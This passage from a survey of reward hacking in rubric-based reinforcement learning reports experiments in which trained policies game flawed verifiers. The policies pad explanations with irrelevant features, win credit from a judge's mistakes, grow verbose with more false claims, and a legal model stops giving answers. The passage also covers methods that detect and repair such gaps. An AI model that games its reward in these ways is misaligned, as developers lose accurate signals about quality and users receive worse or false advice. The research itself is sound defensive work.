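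The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, any extreme change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and the missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the illustration, lowering the minimum from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the final true value from 1.26 to −3.32. Diminishing returns satisfy the first condition if the value of each extra unit of an attribute shrinks towards zero. Without diminishing returns, leaving out an attribute can be harmless. For example, if the true value were a + b + c, every division of the 12 units would be worth 12.

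Real training often departs from these assumptions. A missing skill may depend on the rewarded ones instead of competing with them, as guided discovery probably did. Developers also stop training long before the proxy reward reaches its maximum, and a KL penalty may keep the policy close to the reference model. The theorems show which way heavy optimisation pushes a missing attribute, but not how much damage a few hundred training steps will do.

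### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward hackable if raising it can lower the true reward. This is possible when the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that can clean three equally valuable rooms. A proxy reward that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, never scores a less valuable set of clean rooms above a more valuable one. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. The same reasoning applies to a rubric of equally valuable one-point criteria. Leaving out one criterion can't put a worse response ahead of a better one, but leaving out two can, because together they are worth more than one listed criterion.

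The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy that ignores the kitchen gives them average rewards of 0.5 and 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is possible, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or scores them all equally. The result holds even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum. Language models choose their words by sampling, so the result for random policies is the relevant one for them.

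The result is less severe for a finite list of policies, where a safe proxy that differs from the true reward usually exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for such a proxy to exist. If each policy is plotted as a point according to how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one line.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this standard for safety is too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be. A hackable proxy has at least one misleading pair of policies, but training might never reach either of them. Some pairs are also harmless, for example when one policy is excellent by the true reward but scores so badly on the proxy that training never finds it. The theorem therefore means that a developer can't rule out hacking by showing that the criteria are a simplified version of what experts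 want, and needs experiments to find out whether hacking happens and how bad it is.

### An experiment with an exact true reward

Most experiments can't measure the true reward, so they rely on a stronger judge or a separate benchmark. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly.

The task concerns access gates, ordered lists of rules that decide whether an AI agent may use a tool. The decision depends on ten features of a request, including the user's role, the strength of their login, the destination of the data and any previous violations. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all. The language model receives the rules, a request and the gate's decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

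A good explanation lists exactly the features that determined the decision. Suppose a rule blocks interns from sending data to public websites. Together, the features "intern" and "public website" guarantee a block whatever the other eight features are, but neither is enough alone. Arunkumar and colleagues call such a set a minimal sufficient reason, and their program finds all such sets for each request.

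The true reward is the F1 score

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. P, the precision, is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. R, the recall, is the share of the best-matching reason that the explanation covers. If an explanation cites eight features, and the three relevant ones make up a complete reason, then P is 0.375, R is 1 and F1 is about 0.55.

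Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with this exact reward, and again with each of seven flawed verifiers. They had also audited the verifiers on prepared explanations whose true scores they knew. In the table, selection error is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. The next column shows the verifier's average score minus the true score. Where there are two final results, they come from two training runs. The model's true reward before training was 0.731.

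| Verifier | Selection error | Average overrating | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Checks whether the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
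| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Can't tell some similar features apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Has a language model identify the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The third and fourth verifiers are the closest to a rubric with a missing criterion, because neither penalises irrelevant features. The policy exploited this by padding its explanations with them. In the two runs with the third verifier, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. In one late example, the verifier gave a perfect score to an explanation that cited eight features, of which only three mattered, because a list of nearly all the features is bound to include enough to guarantee the decision.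 The explanations did not get longer in words, so a developer watching only their length would have missed the problem.

The verifier that checked only the decision failed for a different reason. Nearly every response stated the decision correctly, so all the rewards in a group were the same, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Random misreading wasted part of the training signal but gave the policy nothing to exploit. The last three verifiers in the table did little or no harm. Their scores were often wrong, but they mostly ranked explanations in the right order, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on that order.

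### Predicting the damage before training

For these runs, the audit figures account for most of the differences in damage, which is the exact-reward runs' average of 0.871 minus the result with the flawed verifier. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the formula

damage ≈ β · s · u

Here s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps in which the rewards within a group differ. β is 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. For the first run with the third verifier, u was 0.547, so the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.21, compared with measured damage of 0.204. Overrating is more dangerous because it can reward a bad habit that the policy is able to learn, while underrating mostly wastes good examples.

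This was a fit to runs that had already finished, so Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with new software, two model families and several training settings, and found the same main patterns. Padding appeared in every new run. The verifier that checks whether the cited features guarantee the decision caused some damage in all ten, and more than two standard errors of damage in seven.

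The size of the damage did not replicate. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new runs, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original ones. The values of β were also much smaller. Overrating was still worse than underrating, but the estimate of how much worse was very imprecise. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether numerical precision, the number of trainable parameters or longer training explained the difference, and none did. The model's initial skill did matter in one case, where starting from a more capable version of the same model raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087. Developers can therefore use this kind of audit to identify dangerous verifiers, but not yet to predict how much quality a model will lose in training.

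The policy also padded its explanations of real access rules that it had never seen. It cited nearly every relevant feature, but its precision was among the lowest of the models tested. It still had the highest average F1, at 0.779, because indiscriminate citation happened to score well on these rules. The differences in F1 were within the margin of error, but they show how a combined score can hide a fault that is visible in its parts. Repeating the training on real rules was uninformative because the task was so easy that even the exact reward often gave every response in a group the same score.

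### Verifier errors and missing criteria

A rubric reward can fail because the judge model misapplies a criterion or because the rubric is missing one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. For each set of prompts, they trained one copy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

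A panel of three leading models not used in training supplied the reference verdicts. On the untrained model's responses, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. The panel members agreed with human experts about as much as experts agree with each other on similar tasks, so the panel is a useful but imperfect reference.

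To find out what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its responses every 25 steps. They looked only at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated what share of that credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate.

| Judge used in training | Field | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
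| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of newly earned credit was for criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. The same judge had wrongly accepted only about 10% of medical criteria on the untrained model's responses, which means training had concentrated the policy's gains on the judge's mistakes. The same rise in exploitation appeared with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, so it was not just a weakness of small models.

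With the weak judge, the medical policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, which confirms that its answers got worse. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, such as one of two necessary warnings. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the response only implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. Many of these mistakes are easier to make when a criterion combines several requirements, which PRBench tries to prevent by requiring each criterion to test one thing.

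### A warning signal from the policy itself

A panel of leading models is expensive to consult throughout training. As a cheaper warning sign, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten responses to a prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those responses with the rubric in view and without it:

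gap = average of ( log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it )

Both log-probabilities are per-token averages. If they are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap close to zero means the policy has learned to write without the rubric much as it would with it.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the reward based on the panel's verdicts, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing near the point where the panel's reward peaked, while the training reward kept rising. A developer could have used the gap to decide when to stop training.

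However, the gap can reveal a misapplied rubric much more easily than an incomplete one, because the target responses come from a policy that is trying to satisfy the rubric. If the rubric has no criterion for brevity, those responses don't have to be brief.

### When the verifier is right and the rubric is incomplete

The strong judge made fewer verifier errors, which made it easier to examine omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with this judge against the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged the same kind of comparison without them.

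Without the rubrics, the panel also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness was the only quality that improved, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that required something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was on avoiding faults or on verified correctness. Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault and correctness criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share of safety disclaimers present rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the panel's safety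 rating did not rise.

Responses also became almost three times as long and contained more false claims. An expert can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every false or distracting sentence a model might add. In terms of the earlier illustration, completeness is a rewarded attribute, but the reward does little to preserve accuracy or brevity.

Training with a stronger judge made the drop in overall rating smaller but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. On HealthBench conversations, the overall rating of the medical policy trained with the strong judge fell by only 0.24 points.

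The evidence that omissions caused this decline is only suggestive, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not add the missing criteria and retrain, and they ran each configuration once. The weighted sum could also explain part of the decline, since it lets gains on some criteria offset losses on others. The judges without rubrics were given definitions of five qualities, including conciseness, and told to pay special attention to factual correctness. Those instructions may partly explain why they preferred the shorter responses. No physicians took part in the comparison.

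### A legal model that stopped answering

A reward can also omit the main purpose of the task. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately trained an 8-billion-parameter model to sound like a lawyer, without rewarding it for being right. Their hand-written reward counted citations, legal terms and words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. It measured each count in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, capped at three in either direction.

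The test had 320 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as jurisdiction, hearsay and consumer contracts. The model's instructions were to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, counting missing answers as wrong | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers among those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
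| Average citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Average legal terms | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model became wordier and more legalistic, and it stopped answering some questions. These missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy. Among the answers it did give, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but this does not show that its legal reasoning improved, because the increase rests on only about 35 answers. The same measure fell on a smaller set of questions.

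Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and argue that it is the best response to such a reward. A bare "Answer: Yes" would score about −1.1, while the average reward in the second half of training was about 1.0. But this shows only that short answers score lower. A long response that ends with an answer would score about the same as a long one that doesn't, as long as there is room for both the long text and the answer.

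Responses in this experiment were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward kept increasing up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in that limit. The average response grew from 136 tokens to about 250, so many responses probably ran out of space before the final line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or ran out of room, and that a test with a higher limit would help settle it. Under either explanation, the reward caused the failure, because it increased with length and gave no credit for an answer.

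The decline began early, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, when accuracy on a set of 84 questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01 then, so a policy can lose a quality that the reward ignores before it has moved far from the starting model. This result, like the others, comes from a single training run.

A weak check of citations can also give false reassurance. After training, a program found 12 case names in the responses to the 84 questions, and all 12 passed a plausibility test, which for case names required only that each party's name have at least three letters. One name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. Checking the names against a legal database could have shown which of the cases existed.

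No lawyer would design this reward for real use, but it isolates a risk that also exists in more sensible rubrics, where criteria about form are usually easier to verify than criteria about substance.

### Outdated knowledge

A written criterion records what an expert believed when writing it. If the rules change later, the verifier can keep applying the old ones without any sign of a fault.

Arunkumar and colleagues included this case in their experiment. In the audit of one gate, they deleted each rule in turn and counted how many of the 124,416 possible decisions changed. Deleting the most important rule changed 10.1% of them, and deleting the least important changed 2.3%. Without the most important rule, the selection error was only 0.042, because the verifier still usually ranked the better explanation first.

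The damage in training was also negligible when a rule was deleted from the verifier's copy of each training gate. The two policies finished with true rewards of 0.875 and 0.840, close to the average of 0.871 with the exact reward. The outdated verifier scored these policies far too low, averaging 0.619 and 0.458 near the end of training. This probably did little harm because an error about the decision tends to lower the score of every response in a group, which leaves their order unchanged. In the repeated experiment, the difference from training with the exact reward was also small, at 0.006.

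This result is encouraging, but it transfers poorly to most expert advice. The prompt gave the policy the current rules and the correct decision, so it never had to learn either from the outdated verifier. A model giving medical advice usually answers from memory. If guidelines stop recommending a drug but the rubric still requires it, a response that recommends the drug will always score higher than an otherwise equal one that doesn't. Training will then teach the outdated advice.

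If no criterion covers the new drug, the policy may still recommend it because of what it learned before reinforcement learning, whereas an outdated criterion trains the policy against using that knowledge.

### Regional and contested knowledge

Some criteria are correct in one place and wrong in another. "Tells the user to call 911" suits a user in the United States but penalises the right advice to someone in France, where the number is 112. "Tells the user to call the local emergency number" works in both countries. Legal criteria are harder to generalise because the substance of the answer changes with the jurisdiction. PRBench's questions hint at the jurisdiction, and a policy trained only on such questions may not learn to ask for it when a user leaves it out.

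Other knowledge is disputed among experts everywhere. If a rubric adopts one side's position, the policy loses reward for presenting the other, even if a sizeable minority of experts hold it. A criterion such as "explains that experts disagree about this treatment" can reward presenting both positions, but whoever writes it has to know about the dispute.

A learned reward model can represent disagreement between experts, but training a policy on it may still remove the minority's view. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if 60% of physicians prefer advice A to advice B, A scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, higher than B. The policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty with weight β multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(0.405/β). With equal starting odds, it would produce A about 25,000 times as often as B at β = 0.04, and would match the experts' 60–40 split only at β = 1. Actual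 training rarely reaches this optimum, but it still pushes the policy towards near-unanimity on a question that divides experts.

### Whether learned reward models avoid these gaps

Learned reward models might avoid these gaps, since people's choices can reflect qualities that nobody wrote down. Mahmoud and colleagues' results give this argument some support, because judges without the rubrics penalised false claims and padding, which the rubrics mostly left out.

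A reward model can learn from comparisons only what affects people's choices. Suppose annotators compare two medical answers. One is correct, while the other is easier to read but recommends a dangerous combination of drugs. If 10% of annotators notice the danger and all of them choose the correct answer, while 70% of the others choose the readable one, the dangerous answer wins 63% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it higher. One pharmacist would have prevented this by writing a criterion against the combination, provided the verifier applied it correctly.

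The comparisons must also include the relevant failures, and OpenAI's first safety data had too few of them. Annotators' knowledge can have regional gaps, as their preference for a US suicide hotline showed.

The theory of omitted attributes applies unchanged to learned rewards. If annotators can't perceive c, their choices depend only on a and b, and a reward model that predicts those choices perfectly is the proxy in the earlier illustration. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before release.

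*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats hand-coded and learned rewards in a single framework. It measures how many bits of information a proxy reward contains about what its designer wants. A choice between two responses conveys at most one bit. A ranking of nine responses, as in OpenAI's early work, conveys at most about 18.5 bits, because there are 362,880 possible orders. The length of written instructions also limits how much information they can convey.

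They argue that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed reward for outcomes would tend to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supplied an impractically large amount of information. Their argument concerns systems that know their environment well enough to find the best possible strategy, and they note that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign. It also applies more directly to rewards for outcomes, such as a student's later test score, than to rubrics that assess the text of a response. Still, switching from written rules to comparisons does not remove the limit on information, which applies to both.

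Written rewards tend to leave out what experts forgot, could not express or did not expect a model to do, while learned rewards tend to leave out what annotators did not notice or never saw in the comparisons. Combining the two can cover more than either alone, as when OpenAI's rules corrected an overcautious reward model, but only where one contains knowledge that the other lacks. If the pharmacist is among neither the experts nor the annotators, neither reward will penalise the dangerous combination of drugs.

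## Finding omissions and correcting the reward

A developer who suspects that a reward leaves something out can look for the gap before training, change the reward while the policy learns, or repair it after the policy misbehaves. Verifier audits and the self-internalization gap mostly reveal misapplied criteria, but finding a missing criterion requires knowledge that the reward does not contain. Some methods get this knowledge from people, but most get it from another language model, whose knowledge may also be incomplete.

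### Attacking a rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for omissions in a rubric by trying to exploit it before any policy can. In one example, a question asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the response names Paris, so a response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

Their method, RubricArmor, works in rounds:

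1. An attacker model reads the rubric and writes a response that should meet every criterion but still fail the task. It also describes the fault.
2. A verifier grades the response. The attack continues only if the response gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which has no access to the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the response now loses marks and a reviewer model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

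The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

To test the rubrics, the researchers measured how often each kind gave the better of two responses the higher score, averaged over nine sets of comparisons.

| How a model produced the rubric | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the question | 70.1% |
| Revised after describing possible faults, without writing a response | 71.7% |
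| Revised after writing a response that meets the rubric, with no deliberate fault | 72.8% |
| Refined with strong answers, as in *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% |
| Full attack and repair | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped only a little. Most of the gain came from writing an actual response that exploits the rubric and confirming that it is bad. The rubrics barely grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark), so the repairs mainly improved existing criteria.

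The researchers then wrote rubrics for 2,000 ordinary chat prompts and used them to train three small models. On HealthBench's hard conversations, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 28.9 across five qualities before training, 29.6 after training with directly written rubrics, and 32.2 after training with RubricArmor's. Physicians wrote the test criteria, and training never used them, so the model could not have learned to exploit them. Completeness improved most. Accuracy rose only from 21.4 to 23.8, and two rival methods scored higher on it.

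One model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If it has no information about an interaction between two drugs, it won't generate an attack that combines them or detect the fault if such an attack appears by chance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can end up in the rubric. A physician could serve as the judge instead, but the experiments did not include this.

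Rubricon includes a similar check that starts from a good response instead of a bad one. Tkachenko and colleagues have a model write a response that tries to meet every criterion. A reviewer model, which sees only the task and the response, then lists what a high-quality answer would still need. The check can find missing content as well as undetected faults, but only content that the reviewer knows about.

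### Asking people about goals and trade-offs

People can supply knowledge that a model lacks, but they rarely list everything they care about when asked. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a structured way to draw out the rest. A person lists the objectives of a task and explains why each one matters, then explains why those reasons matter, until they reach goals that matter in themselves. For a route planner, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways to "minimise time". A reward for saving time also covers delays that nobody listed, such as a street parade.

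The designer then finds something measurable for each goal, such as the trip's duration in seconds. To avoid measuring the same thing twice, the designer draws a diagram of which measurements affect which others. A measurement can be left out if the chosen ones already account for all its direct causes. A standard network algorithm finds the set that accounts for everything and takes the fewest resources to measure.

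The weights come from "would you rather" questions about invented outcomes. Suppose the penalty for a trip is w_t per minute plus w_c per dollar. If a person prefers a 40-minute trip that costs $4 to a 30-minute trip that costs $10, then

40w_t + 4w_c < 30w_t + 10w_c

so w_c > 1.67w_t, which means that saving a dollar matters more than saving 1.67 minutes. The next question aims to cut the remaining range of weights roughly in half, so a few good questions can narrow it quickly. The drawback is that every answer permanently rules out part of the range, so one careless answer can exclude the right weights. Experts do answer inconsistently, like the pathologists who changed their own diagnoses on a second reading. The case for this framework rests on theory, not on trials with experts.

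*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests a related method called EARS on three simulated tasks: setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to patients with diabetes, and controlling vehicles on a highway. In EARS, two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss what people might want and what the system can measure. They turn this discussion into features, such as the share of the population in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown, and guess a likely range for each.

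EARS then generates outcomes by choosing random values within those ranges, and asks which of two outcomes is better. The two differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. The answers determine the weights.

The researchers also tried the simpler approach of describing the goal to a language model and having it write the reward function. With an extremely detailed description, the model often wrote a reward no closer to the true one than it did with no description. They measured closeness by comparing how the two rewards ranked 500 records of behaviour. EARS came much closer to the true reward, even when the questions were answered by a language model that had only a written statement of the goals.

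This suggests that specific questions about trade-offs can reveal more than a longer brief. However, the tasks involved numerical control, and writing a medical rubric may be different. The true reward function or a language model, rather than a person, answered every question. Experts could answer them, but however many they answered, they could not give a weight to a goal that neither model raised.

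### Dropping criteria at random

Some methods keep the rubric but change how training uses it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A policy might learn to open every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy the criterion "well organised", but with dropout this habit no longer earns a reward at every step.

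Suppose two responses are each 4 points ahead of their group's average. One owes its lead to a single criterion, and the other to four criteria that contribute 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2 points. But the single-criterion lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the other has a standard deviation of 1. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvement than from a trick that satisfies one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not as a proven explanation.

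The models were trained on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy on separate test prompts with their own rubrics. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model, where "late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
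|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have worked better, since the policy at that point scored 67.5 in science, about 10 points above the late average with dropout. Knowing when to stop requires a better judge than the one used in training. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much but was affordable for occasional checks.

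Dropping about 60% of the criteria lowered the late medical score to 27.7, slightly below the score without dropout, probably because too few criteria remained to cover what matters.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria restate one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit raised late scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points over dropping criteria individually.

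These gains may be partly chance, because nearly every result comes from one training run. The exception is a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medicine, where two runs that dropped half the criteria individually had late scores of 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. Dropout therefore helped by 3 points in one run and not at all in the other. The 2.8-point gain from dropping groups is measured against the weaker of these two runs.

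Dropout cannot supply a criterion that the full rubric lacks. It also removes a criterion about a vital drug warning as often as one about formatting. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must always count, but did not test this.

### Rewording criteria during training

Even when a rubric includes a criterion, loose wording can lead a judge model to credit responses that don't meet it. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a stent who asks how often to come in for check-ups and whether this depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives, but the judge model credited a response that said only that guidelines vary by region.

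To find out how common this is, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%.

MetaRubric changes both the judging and the rubric. For each criterion, the judge gives separate scores for whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the score for that criterion. If a criterion requires asking where the patient lives, a response that never asks should therefore get no credit for it, even if the judge is generous with the first score.

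Training pauses at intervals to update the rubrics. Groups of criteria that the policy often fails gain weight, within limits that keep a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. A model then uses the policy's responses to find unclear wording. It might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The new wording is kept only if it makes the judge's verdicts match a reference panel's more closely on 20 other cases and a reviewer model confirms that the requirement has not changed.

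Fan and Yoon compared several ways of training a 4-billion-parameter model. The medical column shows the accuracy score on HealthBench's hard conversations. The dental column shows results on a test of questions about X-rays, for which they used a version of the model that can read images.

| Training | Medical | Dental |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| GRPO | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO | 13.3 | 25.7 |
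| MetaRubric | 13.0 | 26.4 |
| New run with MetaRubric's final rubrics, with no further updates | 9.0 | 21.8 |

MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO on both tests, but changing only the training algorithm achieved nearly as much. More surprisingly, a new policy trained on the final rubrics (last row) scored lower than the one trained with ordinary GRPO, although it should have done well if the updates had simply produced better rubrics. Fan and Yoon suggest that the sequence of updates matters because each one targets errors the policy is making at the time. Each result comes from one run, so the differences could also be partly due to chance. Either way, the final rubrics may not be a better standard to reuse.

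MetaRubric can't fill a true omission, because its rules forbid revisions that add requirements. This rule keeps the criteria from drifting away from the experts' intentions and towards what the policy already does, but only when the reviewer model recognises a change of meaning. By the end of training, MetaRubric had changed the wording or a label of 45% of the HealthBench criteria, which physicians originally wrote. The same model, GPT-5.4-mini, proposed the new wording, reviewed it and supplied the reference verdicts.

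### Adding criteria as behaviour changes

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add new requirements during training because nobody can predict every habit a policy will develop. For example, policies trained with rubrics have learned to praise their own answers with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which can persuade a judge model that the advice is relevant.

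At each step, the method pairs responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier version. A language model, o3-mini, looks for meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates. Eight comparisons for a prompt typically yield about eight new criteria, which are added to the original ones in the reward.

The researchers also derive a limit on how far missing criteria can mislead a training step. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of written and unwritten criteria. The difference between the update that training makes and the one it should make is then at most

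(size of the policy's typical response to a reward) × (total weight of the unwritten criteria)

The first term is the root mean square of the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities. If the unwritten criteria have a total weight of 12 and the method finds criteria accounting for 9 of that, the limit falls by three-quarters. This is only a worst case, and it assumes the new criteria are correct and have the right weights.

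The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on everyday prompts and on problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, all with human-written rubrics. Having a model add criteria during training improved results by up to 8% over the human rubrics alone. The gains appeared on public benchmarks and on new prompts scored only with human-written criteria, so the policy was not just learning to satisfy the added criteria.

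The instructions require o3-mini to base every criterion on one of the two responses rather than on its own knowledge. This keeps it from inventing requirements, but it also restricts the method to differences that appear in the responses. If neither response warns about a dangerous drug combination, the comparison gives no reason to add a criterion about it. If only one does, o3-mini still has to recognise that the warning is correct and important.

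### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) takes a different view of omissions. It treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, not as a complete statement of it. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the key assumption is that designers tend to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. In symbols,

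P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp( k × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in those situations )

where a larger k means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose a physician, thinking only of adult patients, writes a rubric that rewards recommending the standard dose of a drug. The physician might believe that the dose is right for everyone, or only for adults. Under either belief, the rubric rewards good advice for adults, so it gives no reason to favor one belief over the other.

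Now a parent asks about a child. Recommending the dose might be worth 1 point if it is right for everyone, and −10 if it is harmful to children. If both are equally likely, the expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5, so a system that reasons this way would avoid recommending the dose, while the literal rubric would still award the point. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that experiments with inverse reward design reduced reward hacking. It also describes systems that ask the user about the situations where the system is most uncertain, so that a person supplies the missing knowledge.

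*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to designers who write a separate reward for each situation. The method looks for a true reward that would explain them all. Experts similarly write rubrics for single prompts, so in principle a large set of rubrics could reveal a general standard that no single rubric states.

Two obstacles make this method hard to use with language models. Calculating the probabilities requires knowing how the policy would have behaved under each alternative reward, which could mean a separate training run for each one. The method also considers only the candidate true rewards on its list, so if none of them differs for children, it won't produce any uncertainty about the dose.

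### Learning a correction after a failure

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward worked in the original situations. Once it has clearly failed, a developer could discard it and learn a new one from comparisons, but this also discards the parts that were right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction:

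repaired reward = written reward + g

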